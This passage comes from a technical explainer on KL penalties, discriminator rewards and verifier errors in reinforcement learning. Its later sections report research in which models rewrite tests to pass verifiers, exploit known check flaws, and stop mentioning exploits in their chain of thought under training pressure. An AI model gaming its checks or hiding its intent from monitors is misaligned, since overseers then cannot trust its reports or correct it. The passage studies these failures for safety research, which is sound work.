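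The KL log could have looked normal during such a run, because the penalty still kept the policy close to natural text. The reward model's score would have been more informative, since it should fall steadily when training optimises its negative. People were also rating outputs during some of the project's runs. Ziegler and colleagues suggest borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that any rater who saw such text could halt training.

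## Adding a discriminator that compares outputs with real data

The reference model in a KL penalty only approximates real text or music. A discriminator compares the policy's outputs with the real data directly. It is a classifier that estimates the probability D that an output came from the data rather than the policy, and training adds a reward that increases with D. The classifier has to keep learning as the policy changes, and its mistakes become errors in the reward.

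### Training two networks against each other

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The policy produces a batch of outputs.
2. The discriminator learns to tell that batch from an equal number of real examples.
3. The policy takes a reinforcement learning step, with a reward calculated from D.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adapted this procedure for reinforcement learning. It came from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce samples that a classifier cannot tell from data. They had recordings of an expert controlling simulated robots but no reward, so the discriminator's score was the whole reward. The discriminator scored state-action pairs, which pushed the policy to match the expert's occupancy measure, the distribution of state-action pairs the expert produces. On a simulated humanoid, the method matched the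 expert, while directly copying the recorded actions never got above 60% of the expert's performance.

The method is closely related to a KL penalty. If p is the probability of an output in the real data, the best possible discriminator is

D* = p / (p + π), so that D*/(1 − D*) = p/π.

A reward of log[D*/(1 − D*)] therefore averages −KL(π‖p), which is a KL penalty measured from the data instead of from a model of it. Ho and Ermon's reward, written so that D is high for real data, is −log(1 − D). Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, show that with the best discriminator its average is

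log 2 − KL(π‖m),

where m is the average of the two distributions. This is at most log 2, or 0.69, and reaches that value only when the policy matches the data exactly. If the logged average is well above 0.69, the discriminator is out of date or wrong, though the outputs need not be bad.

### An accompanist that repeated safe chords

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) uses a discriminator to keep a policy from becoming monotonous. The policy plays chords under a live melody and must choose each chord before it knows the melody note that will sound with it. Its reward came from learned models that scored how well the chords fitted the melody, with penalties for invalid output, long silences, stopping early and playing one chord more than four times in a row.

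The policy settled on a few safe chords under this reward. Alternating between two chords does not break the rule against repetition. A musician who tried an earlier system with the same penalties complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

The objective also contained a KL penalty for diverging from a model that had access to the whole melody. Wu and colleagues found this penalty insufficient. But they used a coefficient of only 0.001, at which one unit of reward offsets 1,000 nats of divergence, so the result is weak evidence about a stronger penalty.

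They added an adversarial reward, −log(1 − D), to the other rewards with equal weight. If the discriminator learns too fast, it gives every output a D near zero, and the policy gets no useful signal about which outputs were better. They therefore updated the discriminator only once for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps. After that, they updated it only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeded 1.0. In a run of 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator was updated 67 times, 27 of them after the first 200 steps.

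The table gives results on songs from the training collections and from a separate collection. Harmony is the share of time during which the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of outputs contains.

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, separate collection | Diversity, separate collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
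| Before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords, the earlier system | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| New system without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| New system with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Chords in the original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Over three training seeds, diversity on the test songs averaged 25.5 with it and 20.9 without it, a gap several times the variation between seeds. Harmony rose by only about as much as the variation between seeds. When Wu and colleagues replaced PPO with a version of GRPO, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6. One weakness is that the diversity score relies on the chord encoder of a reward model used to train the policy.

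Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. They played a set melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. On average, they rated the system with the discriminator highest for how well it matched the melody, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation and control. Unlike the table, these ratings do not isolate the discriminator's contribution, because the musicians did not play with a version of the new system that lacked only the discriminator, and ReaLchords also lacked the new system's entropy bonus and some of its training data.

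### Profiting from the classifier's mistakes

Designers can turn D into a reward in several ways, and the choice affects how much a mistake is worth.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

If the reward is −log(1 − D), raising D from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.3 to the reward, more than raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 does. This reward has no upper limit, so the policy gains most from outputs that the discriminator confidently mistakes for real data. Damani and colleagues use D itself as the reward, partly because it cannot exceed 1 and partly because extreme rewards make the policy's updates noisy.

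Such mistakes are easy to exploit when the discriminator stays fixed. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its written answers alone, using a discriminator's score as the reward. When they froze the discriminator, the policy began exploiting it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than GPT-5-Chat's. They saw no sign of exploitation throughout the run when they kept updating the discriminator. But they chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so readers could not detect this exploit from the final scores alone.

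The music system kept its discriminator frozen for long stretches but updated it when the average reward exceeded 1.0. A perfect discriminator gives an average reward of at most 0.69, so these updates began only after the policy was already exploiting an outdated or mistaken discriminator. This threshold catches exploits that become common but can miss rarer ones. If 5% of outputs received a reward of 4.6 and the rest received 0.6, the average would be 0.8 and the discriminator would stay frozen.

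*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) applies the method to image generation. It treats a higher average reward for generated images than for the reference images as another sign of possible reward hacking.

A discriminator can also correctly judge an output to be realistic and still reward the wrong behaviour. In the music system, it received only the chords, so it could not measure whether they suited the melody. A policy could earn the discriminator's full reward by playing a realistic progression and ignoring the other musician. The separate reward for fitting the melody was meant to prevent this, and the balance between the two rewards mattered. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on the discriminator, harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.456, and diversity did not improve.

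Giving the discriminator the melody as well lowered harmony to 0.467 and diversity to 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator memorised particular pairs of melody and chords. Ye and colleagues also gave their discriminator the prompt, but they had about 200,000 examples, compared with roughly 23,000 songs in Wu and colleagues' dataset. The larger dataset may have made memorisation harder.

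Another music experiment removed the hand-written penalties. The policy then produced sequences that broke the notation, for instance by omitting the symbols that hold a chord after it starts. No real song in the data does this, so a good discriminator should have easily rejected such sequences. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output brought harmony back to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1. An exact check that takes little compute is worth keeping even when a discriminator could in principle learn the same rule.

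### A reward that changes during training

Updating the discriminator removes old exploits but makes the reward unstable. Suppose the real data contain 80% style A and 20% style B, while the policy produces 20% A and 80% B. With the best discriminator, the reward log[D/(1 − D)] is higher for A than for B by log 16, or 2.77. If the policy overshoots to 95% A, the reward under the new best discriminator is higher for B by 1.56, and the policy may swing back and forth.

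The discriminator can also lose its ability to reject outputs that the policy has stopped producing. For example, if a policy switches from inventing answers to refusing to answer, a discriminator trained only on the latest outputs no longer gets training in rejecting invented answers, so they may later earn high rewards again. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by filling half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training, while still training the policy only on fresh outputs.

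In the example with two styles, suppose the stored outputs are half A and half B. Mixing these with fresh outputs reduces the advantage of A from 2.77 to 2.01, so the reward reacts less to a single batch. But the discriminator now compares real data with outputs from both old and new policies, which biases the reward. Ma and colleagues prove that mixing gives a more accurate reward when the reduction in random error outweighs the bias.

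They tested this on the same kind of imitation task as Ye and colleagues. Adding stored comparisons to the fresh ones raised the student models' scores by 1 to 2 percentage points, and the discriminator's accuracy on fresh outputs fell below chance once instead of six times. When its accuracy is below chance, the discriminator scores the student's answer above the teacher's more than half the time, so the policy learns from a reward that is mostly backwards. The improvement in scores is modest, but this accuracy is useful to log.

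A discriminator can also be too accurate to be useful for training. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, train animated characters to copy recorded movements. They warn that a discriminator can score a perfect copy 1 and everything else 0, which gives the policy no information about how to improve. They therefore penalise the discriminator for changing its score too sharply between similar inputs.

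### Rewards for staying alive or ending early

In robotics the discriminator usually gives a reward at every step, so the total depends on the episode's length. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can matter more than anything the discriminator has learned. Most programs give zero reward once an episode ends. A reward of −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the policy has a reason to prolong the episode, while a reward of log D is always negative and gives the policy a reason to end it early.

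Their example of the first case has a starting state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. Another policy reaches the middle, goes back to the start once, and then repeats the expert's route. The best discriminator between these two gives D = 0.5 for the first move, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes. With rewards of −log(1 − D) and a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are

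expert: 0.69 + 0.99 · 1.10 = 1.78

detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 · 0.69 + 0.97 · 1.10 = 2.44.

(The paper uses base-10 logarithms for these rewards, which does not change the ranking.) The detour earns more total reward even though the discriminator correctly identifies the wasted move, because the lowest reward the discriminator can give is zero.

For the opposite case, suppose an expert keeps a robot upright for 100 steps. A policy that imitates it perfectly has D = 0.5 and earns log 0.5, or −0.69, per step, for a total of −69 without discounting. A clumsy policy with D = 0.1 earns −2.30 per step, but if it falls over after five steps, its total is only −11.5, so it scores higher than the perfect imitator. The reward log D − log(1 − D) can be positive or negative, but it has the same problem early in training, when nearly every reward is negative because the discriminator can easily tell the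 policy's behaviour from the expert's.

Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated the bias with a discriminator that had learned nothing and returned 0.5 for every action, so a simulated one-legged robot earned a reward of 0.69 for each step it stayed up. The robot reached about a third of the expert's performance and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions. A good result with −log(1 − D) may therefore be due in large part to the survival bonus, and a run with a constant discriminator is an easy way to find out how much.

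Their remedy treats the end of an episode as a state that the agent enters and never leaves. The discriminator scores that state like any other, according to how often the expert and the policy are in it, and the policy keeps receiving the resulting reward. In the example with the goal, suppose the end state has D = 0.5 and the other scores stay the same. Staying there forever is worth 0.693/(1 − 0.99), or 69.3, before discounting for the time taken to get there. The expert's direct route takes two steps to get there and the detour takes four, so the direct route now has the higher total, 69.7 compared with 69.0.

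The same change stops the robot from gaining reward by falling. Over 100 steps, the clumsy policy now spends 95 steps in an end state that the expert has not entered. If D is 0.1 there too, the policy's total reward is −230, far below the −69 for perfect imitation. In tests with a robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, −log(1 − D) without the change failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned the task.

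The music system avoids the bias in this form because its discriminator gives one score to a whole sequence.

### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

When a task has a verifier, the discriminator no longer has to judge whether an answer is correct. Damani and colleagues multiply the two rewards, so an output that fails the verifier gets 0 regardless of the discriminator's score, D, and one that passes gets D. The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass, so it does not use capacity on recognising obvious failures.

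Damani and colleagues tested reward hacking with arithmetic puzzles in which the model returned a solution and a file of tests. The instructions were to leave the tests unchanged, but the verifier ran whatever tests the model returned, so the model could pass by rewriting them. When trained on the verifier alone, the model hacked almost constantly. With the discriminator, hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell and ended at 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. They suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them as the model's outputs.

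The formula for D* supports this explanation, but it also suggests that exact matching would bring the hacking rate only to about 10%, because about 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. If the policy hacks 90% of the time, the best discriminator gives a hack 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest solution 0.9. If the policy hacks only 1% of the time, a hack gets 0.91 and an honest solution 0.48, so the discriminator scores hacks higher. The 1% result is better than exact matching would give, possibly because the discriminator was imperfect, and an engineer should not rely on it. Removing the hacks from the demonstrations would be safer.

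Damani and colleagues also tried KL penalties with β of 0.001 and 0.01, and hacking stayed above 96%. They attribute this to the penalty acting on individual tokens, many of which appear in both hacked and honest answers. A simpler explanation is that the reference policy had learned to hack from the demonstrations, which kept the penalty small. If it reproduced their 10% rate of hacking, a policy that always hacked would diverge from it by only about ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01, that subtracts 0.023 from a reward of 1. A penalty would need a β of roughly 0.4 to offset the gain from hacking on a problem the model could not solve honestly.

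Multiplying the rewards worked much better than adding them on this task. A hack that passes the verifier but has D = 0.02 scores 1.02 when the rewards are added and 0.02 when they are multiplied. An honest attempt that fails with D = 0.5 scores 0.5 and 0. The hack still scores higher under multiplication, but by only 0.02. This difference stays small only because Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group of eight outputs with one hack at 0.02 and seven zeros, the division would give the hack the same advantage as if its reward were 1.

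The discriminator also improved style. Training on a bug-fixing task raised accuracy from 50% to 65% with or without it, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs without the discriminator and made edits about as small as human ones with it. More than half of the stories written after ordinary training had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and the discriminator brought the mix of styles closer to the human one.

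The story experiment also shows that a discriminator can rely on the wrong feature. When it received the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely as the two networks adapted to each other. Damani and colleagues instead gave it short summaries of plot, style and tone written by another language model, which made training steadier and raised the verifier's reward. They also trained the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, drew half of its generated examples from a store covering the whole run, and stopped updating it whenever its accuracy reached 80%. They say these measures reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

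*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) scores the reasoning as well as the answer. A discriminator judges a mathematical argument in slices of about 320 tokens, and the policy's reward is the fraction of slices judged sound, plus 1 if the answer is correct. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 54.0% to 61.3% for one model and from 43.7% to 53.7% for another. The paper warns that the discriminator may drift towards approving everything while the policy learns to write steps that look plausible but have little content. To counter this, Liu, Ye and colleagues also reward the discriminator when its judgements agree with whether the final answer was right.

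That ties the discriminator to something it cannot influence, but because the two rewards are added, a wrong answer with every slice approved earns 1, as much as a right answer with none approved. Using the fraction of slices approved avoids rewarding length directly, but padding can still raise the score. An argument with one bad slice in four scores 0.75, and adding six trivial but sound slices raises that to 0.9. Multiplying the fraction by the verifier's result would remove the reward for wrong answers, but it would also remove the partial credit that lets the policy learn from problems it has not yet solved.

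*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a reasoning model without a verifier, against a critic that learns from expert demonstrations. On arithmetic puzzles, this method nearly matched training with a verifier. That makes it attractive for tasks such as poetry, where no verifier exists, but any answer the critic wrongly accepts earns full reward.

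## How the penalty affects a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a series of steps, before it answers. A verifier normally checks only the answer, but a KL penalty usually covers every token, including the reasoning. Developers read this reasoning, or have another model read it, partly to check whether a policy is exploiting its reward. In recent experiments, a small KL penalty failed to prevent exploits and made the reasoning less likely to mention them.

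### A small reward for familiar reasoning

Write c for the reasoning and a for the answer. The log-ratio for the whole output splits into two parts:

log [π(c, a)/π_ref(c, a)] = log [π(c)/π_ref(c)] + log [π(a|c)/π_ref(a|c)].

Subtracting β times the first part amounts to a small reward for reasoning that resembles the reference model's, whether or not that reasoning describes what the model then does. If the model needs certain reasoning to get the answer right, the reward for the answer easily outweighs this small reward. The small reward matters when different kinds of reasoning lead to the same answer reward.

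Suppose a policy can exploit a verifier either after ordinary reasoning about the problem or after reasoning that openly describes the exploit. The table uses invented probabilities for the reference model. The last three columns give the divergence, in nats, of a policy that always does what the row describes.

| Reasoning before the exploit | Reference writes this reasoning | Reference then writes the exploit | Divergence, reasoning | Divergence, answer | Total |
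|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 2% | 0.01 | 3.91 | 3.92 |
| Describes the exploit | 1% | 90% | 4.61 | 0.11 | 4.71 |

The ordinary reasoning reduces the KL term by 0.79 nats, which at β = 0.02 lowers the penalty by only 0.016 units of reward. But nothing else in the objective distinguishes the two kinds of reasoning. Outputs with equal rewards have the same relative odds in the optimal policy π* as in the reference model, so 69% of π*'s exploits would follow ordinary reasoning.

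When an exploit is hard to carry out without working through it first, most instances of it follow reasoning that describes it. For example, if the reference model wrote the exploit after ordinary reasoning only once in 10,000 times, about 99% of the exploits in π* would follow reasoning that described them.

### Training on tasks with known flaws

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested the effect in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. They trained models on programming problems whose automatic checks had three known flaws. In the instructions, they described the flaws and asked the model not to use them. The model solved fewer than 2% of these hard problems, so using the flaws was by far the easiest way to earn reward.

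Unfaithful reasoning here means reasoning that does not match the output, for instance when a model exploits a flaw that its reasoning never mentioned. Another language model judged each transcript. The KL penalty was part of the loss, as in GRPO, with a coefficient of β = 0.02.

Olmo-3-32b, an open model, learned to exploit the flaws with or without the penalty, but its reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty across three random seeds. Golechha and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-32b with one seed. About 70% of its reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, compared with about 100% with it.

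A successful exploit earned 4 points, which at this β offsets 200 nats of divergence, so it is not surprising that the penalty failed to stop the exploits. The KL term contributed only about 2–3% of the total loss, but Golechha and colleagues cite earlier work by Vassoyan and colleagues in which 1% was enough to constrain what a model explored. A penalty that is far too weak to prevent an exploit can therefore still change the text around it.

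The agreement between the three Olmo seeds is the best evidence for the effect. The Qwen result is in the same direction, but it comes from one seed, so some of the difference could be variation between runs. The post also doesn't compare the judge's decisions with human labels. A judge that missed some mentions of an exploit would tend to overstate unfaithfulness both with and without the penalty, so missed mentions alone would not explain the gap. They could explain part of it if the penalty made mentions vaguer and harder for the judge to recognise.

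### Why the reasoning changed

Golechha and colleagues think the model would tend to describe the exploit, but the penalty makes the tokens that describe it less likely. This would explain why Olmo's reasoning became faithful when they removed the penalty. They also consider three other explanations:

- The starting model may have a strong habit of writing about honest problem-solving, perhaps because its earlier training used correct reasoning on similar problems. This could account for Qwen's high rate without a penalty, but not for Olmo's faithful reasoning under the same condition.
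- The same three exploits worked on almost every problem, so the model may simply have memorised them. Olmo could have memorised them just as easily without the penalty, yet it still described them.
- The model may work out the exploit internally, with no need to write anything down. Golechha and colleagues find this hard to separate from memorisation. They would expect a model that reasons internally to show more misbehaviour on other tasks, and the models with unfaithful reasoning did not show much.

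They also measured the divergence separately on reasoning and answer tokens, and found much less divergence on the reasoning when it was unfaithful. This fits their explanation but does little to confirm it. Text that describes an exploit is unusual for the reference model, so leaving it out would lower the divergence whatever caused the omission. A better test would be to look for models that describe an exploit early in training and later stop describing it while continuing to use it. Golechha and colleagues suggest that people with access to training records look for this sequence.

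They relate the result to a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, which divides the total reward into one part for the output and one for the reasoning. It predicts unfaithful reasoning when text that scores well on the reasoning part cannot describe what the model must do to score well on the output part. These experiments explicitly rewarded the reasoning only for appearing between the right tags, but the KL penalty implicitly rewarded the content of the reasoning too, and this conflicted with describing an exploit.

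### Penalising only the final answer

Removing the penalty altogether worked for Olmo, but the penalty helps keep a model's reasoning readable. Golechha and colleagues therefore applied it only to the answer tokens, which roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning.

In theory, the change could have had a larger effect. If the penalty in the invented example covers only the answer, it is 3.91 nats when ordinary reasoning precedes the exploit and 0.11 nats when the reasoning describes the exploit. The reference model assigns the exploit a much higher probability after such a description, so an ideal optimiser would always include one.

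One reason this did not happen may be where the penalty was applied. A token-by-token penalty in the loss gives the reasoning no credit for making the answer less surprising, whereas a penalty subtracted from the reward would. Golechha and colleagues did not test subtracting it from the reward, and the gain would be small at β = 0.02, about 0.08 on a reward of 4.

Missing credit does not explain why the answer-only penalty left Olmo's reasoning less faithful than no penalty. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* studies a related problem, in which the reasoning changes even though training evaluates only the outputs. It describes two causes. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalise this to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning can also make safe-looking outputs more likely, so training reinforces both.

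The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so a penalty that pulls answers towards the reference could plausibly affect the reasoning in the first of these ways. This is an inference, because the paper studied training with monitors that score outputs, not KL penalties. The paper also introduces a remedy for each cause, and together the remedies improved task performance and made the reasoning more useful for monitoring.

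An engineer who needs a KL penalty has good reason to try applying it only to the answer, because this is an easy change. But the penalty would then no longer directly restrain the reasoning, which could become hard for people to read.

### Rewarding faithful reasoning

The other remedy added a term that subtracted 0.5 points when the judge found the reasoning unfaithful. With this term, the reasoning became almost completely faithful, even though the KL penalty still covered every token.

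The term was not meant to reduce exploitation. An exploit scores 4 points if the model describes it and 3.5 if it does not, while a failed honest attempt with matching reasoning scores 0. The term helps only if somebody reads the reasoning and then fixes the flaw or stops the run.

The model could also learn to satisfy the judge without giving a faithful account. Golechha and colleagues used the same judge to train the model and to measure the result, so a rate near 100% could partly reflect wording that this judge accepts. They acknowledge that optimising for faithfulness might have adverse effects and are unsure how general those would be. Measurements from human labels, or from a judge not used in training, would be more trustworthy.

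### A higher rate of misalignment

On tests of behaviour outside the training tasks, the models that exploited flaws with faithful reasoning were misaligned about three times as often as those with unfaithful reasoning. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons openly about exploiting a flaw may absorb the bad behaviour more deeply, while a model that doesn't reason openly may only memorise a few tricks. If so, developers face a trade-off between keeping exploits visible in the reasoning and limiting how far the misbehaviour spreads.

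The missing KL penalty cannot be the whole cause, because the rate of misalignment was also high in the model that had both the full penalty and the reward for faithfulness. The penalty may still reduce misalignment by keeping the model closer to its starting point. The comparison covers very few models, all of which learned to exploit the verifier, so it gives no reason to expect faithful reasoning to be harmful in a model that solves its tasks honestly.

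Golechha and colleagues are uncertain how much these results matter for commercial training. The exploits were easy and worked on every problem, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier reported the same exploits in Anthropic's real training environments. Frontier models may already have more faithful reasoning, and outsiders do not know which laboratories use a KL penalty. The effect also depends on the model being able to carry out an exploit without writing about it, so it should be weaker for exploits that require long written reasoning.

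### When a penalty reaches the reasoning by accident

A KL penalty affects what the reasoning says only indirectly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of direct pressure, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. It happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a discussion thread, quotes the main results:

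| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to hacking | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first row shows that the model discussed shortcuts less, but the other two show that it did not take fewer of them. If the solution features rise in proportion to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of hacks the model mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80, so the 61% drop in related terms would greatly exaggerate even that decline.

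In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise in hacking features, because training on a flawed reward can increase hacking even without the penalty.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's announcement of the model, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the incident to illustrate why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result agrees with OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which found that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent.

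A small amount of training pressure on a model's written reasoning may have little visible effect. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how useful the reasoning was for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

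Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with this assessment. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs. OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and all but one affected more outputs than the accidental grading had in any released model. Redwood found these experiments convincing for the properties they measured, but pointed out that a model might stop mentioning something rare and important without changing the overall score. Redwood also thought that training on outputs alone might affect the reasoning more than the small amount of accidental grading did.

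The KL penalty in the UK experiments contributed only 2–3% of the loss, but it covered every output instead of one in 67, so findings about brief accidental grading are weak evidence on whether a KL penalty is harmless over a whole run. Golechha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty on the reasoning counts as optimising it, and that companies claiming not to optimise their models' reasoning should disclose such penalties. They would apply the same rule to other implicit pressures, which could include length penalties, entropy bonuses and training a model to match another model's token probabilities.

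## Checking whether the penalty worked

A run can show rising reward, a moderate KL divergence and innocent-looking reasoning while the policy exploits its verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that studying the logs more closely cannot, in general, reveal the exploit, because the logs can be identical whether the accepted outputs are right or wrong. Checking a penalty therefore requires some information about correctness from a source other than the verifier.

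### Two accepted answers with their labels swapped

Suppose a verifier accepts two answers to a prompt, A and B, but only one is correct. Consider two training runs, one in which A is correct and one in which B is, that start from the same policy and use the same random choices. Both runs sample the same answers and receive the same rewards from the verifier, so their parameters change in the same way. Each later step therefore also starts from identical policies, and the records of the two runs match in every output, reward, probability and gradient.

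A monitor that uses only this record must label A the same way in both cases, so it mislabels A in one of them. It also can't detect whether there are any errors, because the record would be the same if A and B were both correct. It would therefore raise false alarms at the same rate as true ones.

Controlling the errors is difficult for the same reason. Suppose the policy writes A 40% of the time and B 30% of the time, and some method cuts B to 20% without changing A. This works if B is the error, but if A is the error, the method has removed correct answers and kept all the wrong ones. No method that uses only the record can guarantee in both cases that it will reduce errors without losing correct answers, even with more rewards from the same verifier.

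A KL penalty depends on the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to A and B, and swapping the labels changes none of these probabilities. But the penalty does limit how much the policy can change. Moya and colleagues show that if training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the divergence K never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the share of outputs accepted at the start. The probability of an accepted error can then change by at most √(K/2). With p₀ = 0.4 and β = 10, which is a very strong penalty when the reward is 0 or 1, this bound still allows a change of up to about 17 percentage points in either direction.

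Staying close to the reference can even do harm. If the policy favours the correct answer over the incorrect one more strongly than the reference does, a penalty that restores the reference's odds between the two undoes the improvement.

The gradient penalty, which favours flat optima, uses only the verifier's reward and its derivatives. If the verifier accepts every output, the reward is constant and the penalty is zero, no matter how many outputs are wrong. Moya and colleagues tested the penalty in a small simulated task under both labellings. At a weight of 16, it reduced errors without losing correct answers under only one labelling, and less than a quarter of the time. At a weight of 1, it did so only under the other labelling, more than half the time.

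### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes a fixed verifier that accepts or rejects each output and never rejects a correct one. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics reject 7–14% of correct answers on average. Allowing such mistakes only adds possible labellings, so the impossibility result still holds.

The most demanding assumption is that the guarantee must hold for every labelling that fits the verifier's decisions. An engineer usually has more information than those decisions. For example, anyone who reads a program with an empty test function knows that it hasn't solved the problem, and a monitor with this knowledge can succeed. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but particular methods may still work on particular tasks.

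The usual argument for a KL penalty also relies on the outside assumption that the reference rarely makes the errors in question. Auditing the reference can test this assumption. If 2% of its outputs are accepted errors and the policy stays within 0.01 nats of it, the bound above limits the policy's accepted errors to about 9%. At 1 nat, the limit rises to 73%, which is of little use.

### Correcting the update with audits

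Moya and colleagues propose adding the missing information through audits, each of which reveals whether an accepted output is really correct. Their method, projected audit correction, works as follows:

1. Sample a batch of outputs and let the verifier score them.
2. Audit each accepted output with a known probability ρ.
3. From the audited errors, estimate h, the direction in parameter space that makes accepted errors more likely. Each audited error counts 1/ρ times, to stand for those that no one audited.
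4. Estimate g, the direction that makes acceptance more likely, and remove from h the part that points along g.
5. Subtract λ times what remains of h from the ordinary update.

The fourth step is the projection. Accepted outputs are either correct or errors, so if a correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows, any probability it takes from errors must go to correct outputs. The table shows how fast each probability would change for a two-parameter policy with g = (1, 0), h = (0.5, 0.3) and λ = 6.

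| Update | Correct outputs | Accepted errors | All accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward alone | +0.50 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| With the correction, no projection | −0.46 | −1.54 | −2.00 |
| With the projected correction | +1.04 | −0.04 | +1.00 |

Without the projection, the correction suppresses correct outputs along with errors because the two share parameters. After the projection, errors fall only if λ times the squared length of what remains of h exceeds the rate at which the verifier's reward increases errors. Here that rate is 0.5 and the squared length is 0.09, so λ must be above about 5.6. If h pointed exactly along g, nothing would remain after the projection, and no λ would reduce errors.

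The audits must also cover the errors the policy is making, or at least errors that push the parameters in a similar direction. The guarantee holds for exact gradients and correct audit labels. With few audits, the estimate of h is noisy, so a single update can make errors more likely.

The simulated task was a contextual bandit, in which the policy makes one choice per prompt and receives a reward. Each of eight prompts had 16 correct answers, 16 errors that the verifier accepted and 16 answers that it rejected. At the start of training on the verifier alone, the verifier accepted two thirds of outputs. When errors made up 10% of those accepted outputs, correctness rose throughout the run. At 30% it rose and later fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. A single audit early in a run can therefore give a misleadingly good result.

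To test the correction, Moya and colleagues started the three groups at equal probability. The projected correction reduced errors and increased correct answers throughout, while the version without projection at first reduced both errors and correct answers. Errors increased with the gradient penalty and with no correction.

They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model had already seen demonstrations of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. The table gives average percentages on test prompts after 20 rounds of GRPO.

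| Training | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| Verifier reward alone | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Correction without projection, all accepted outputs audited | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Projected correction, all audited | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2 | 4.4 |

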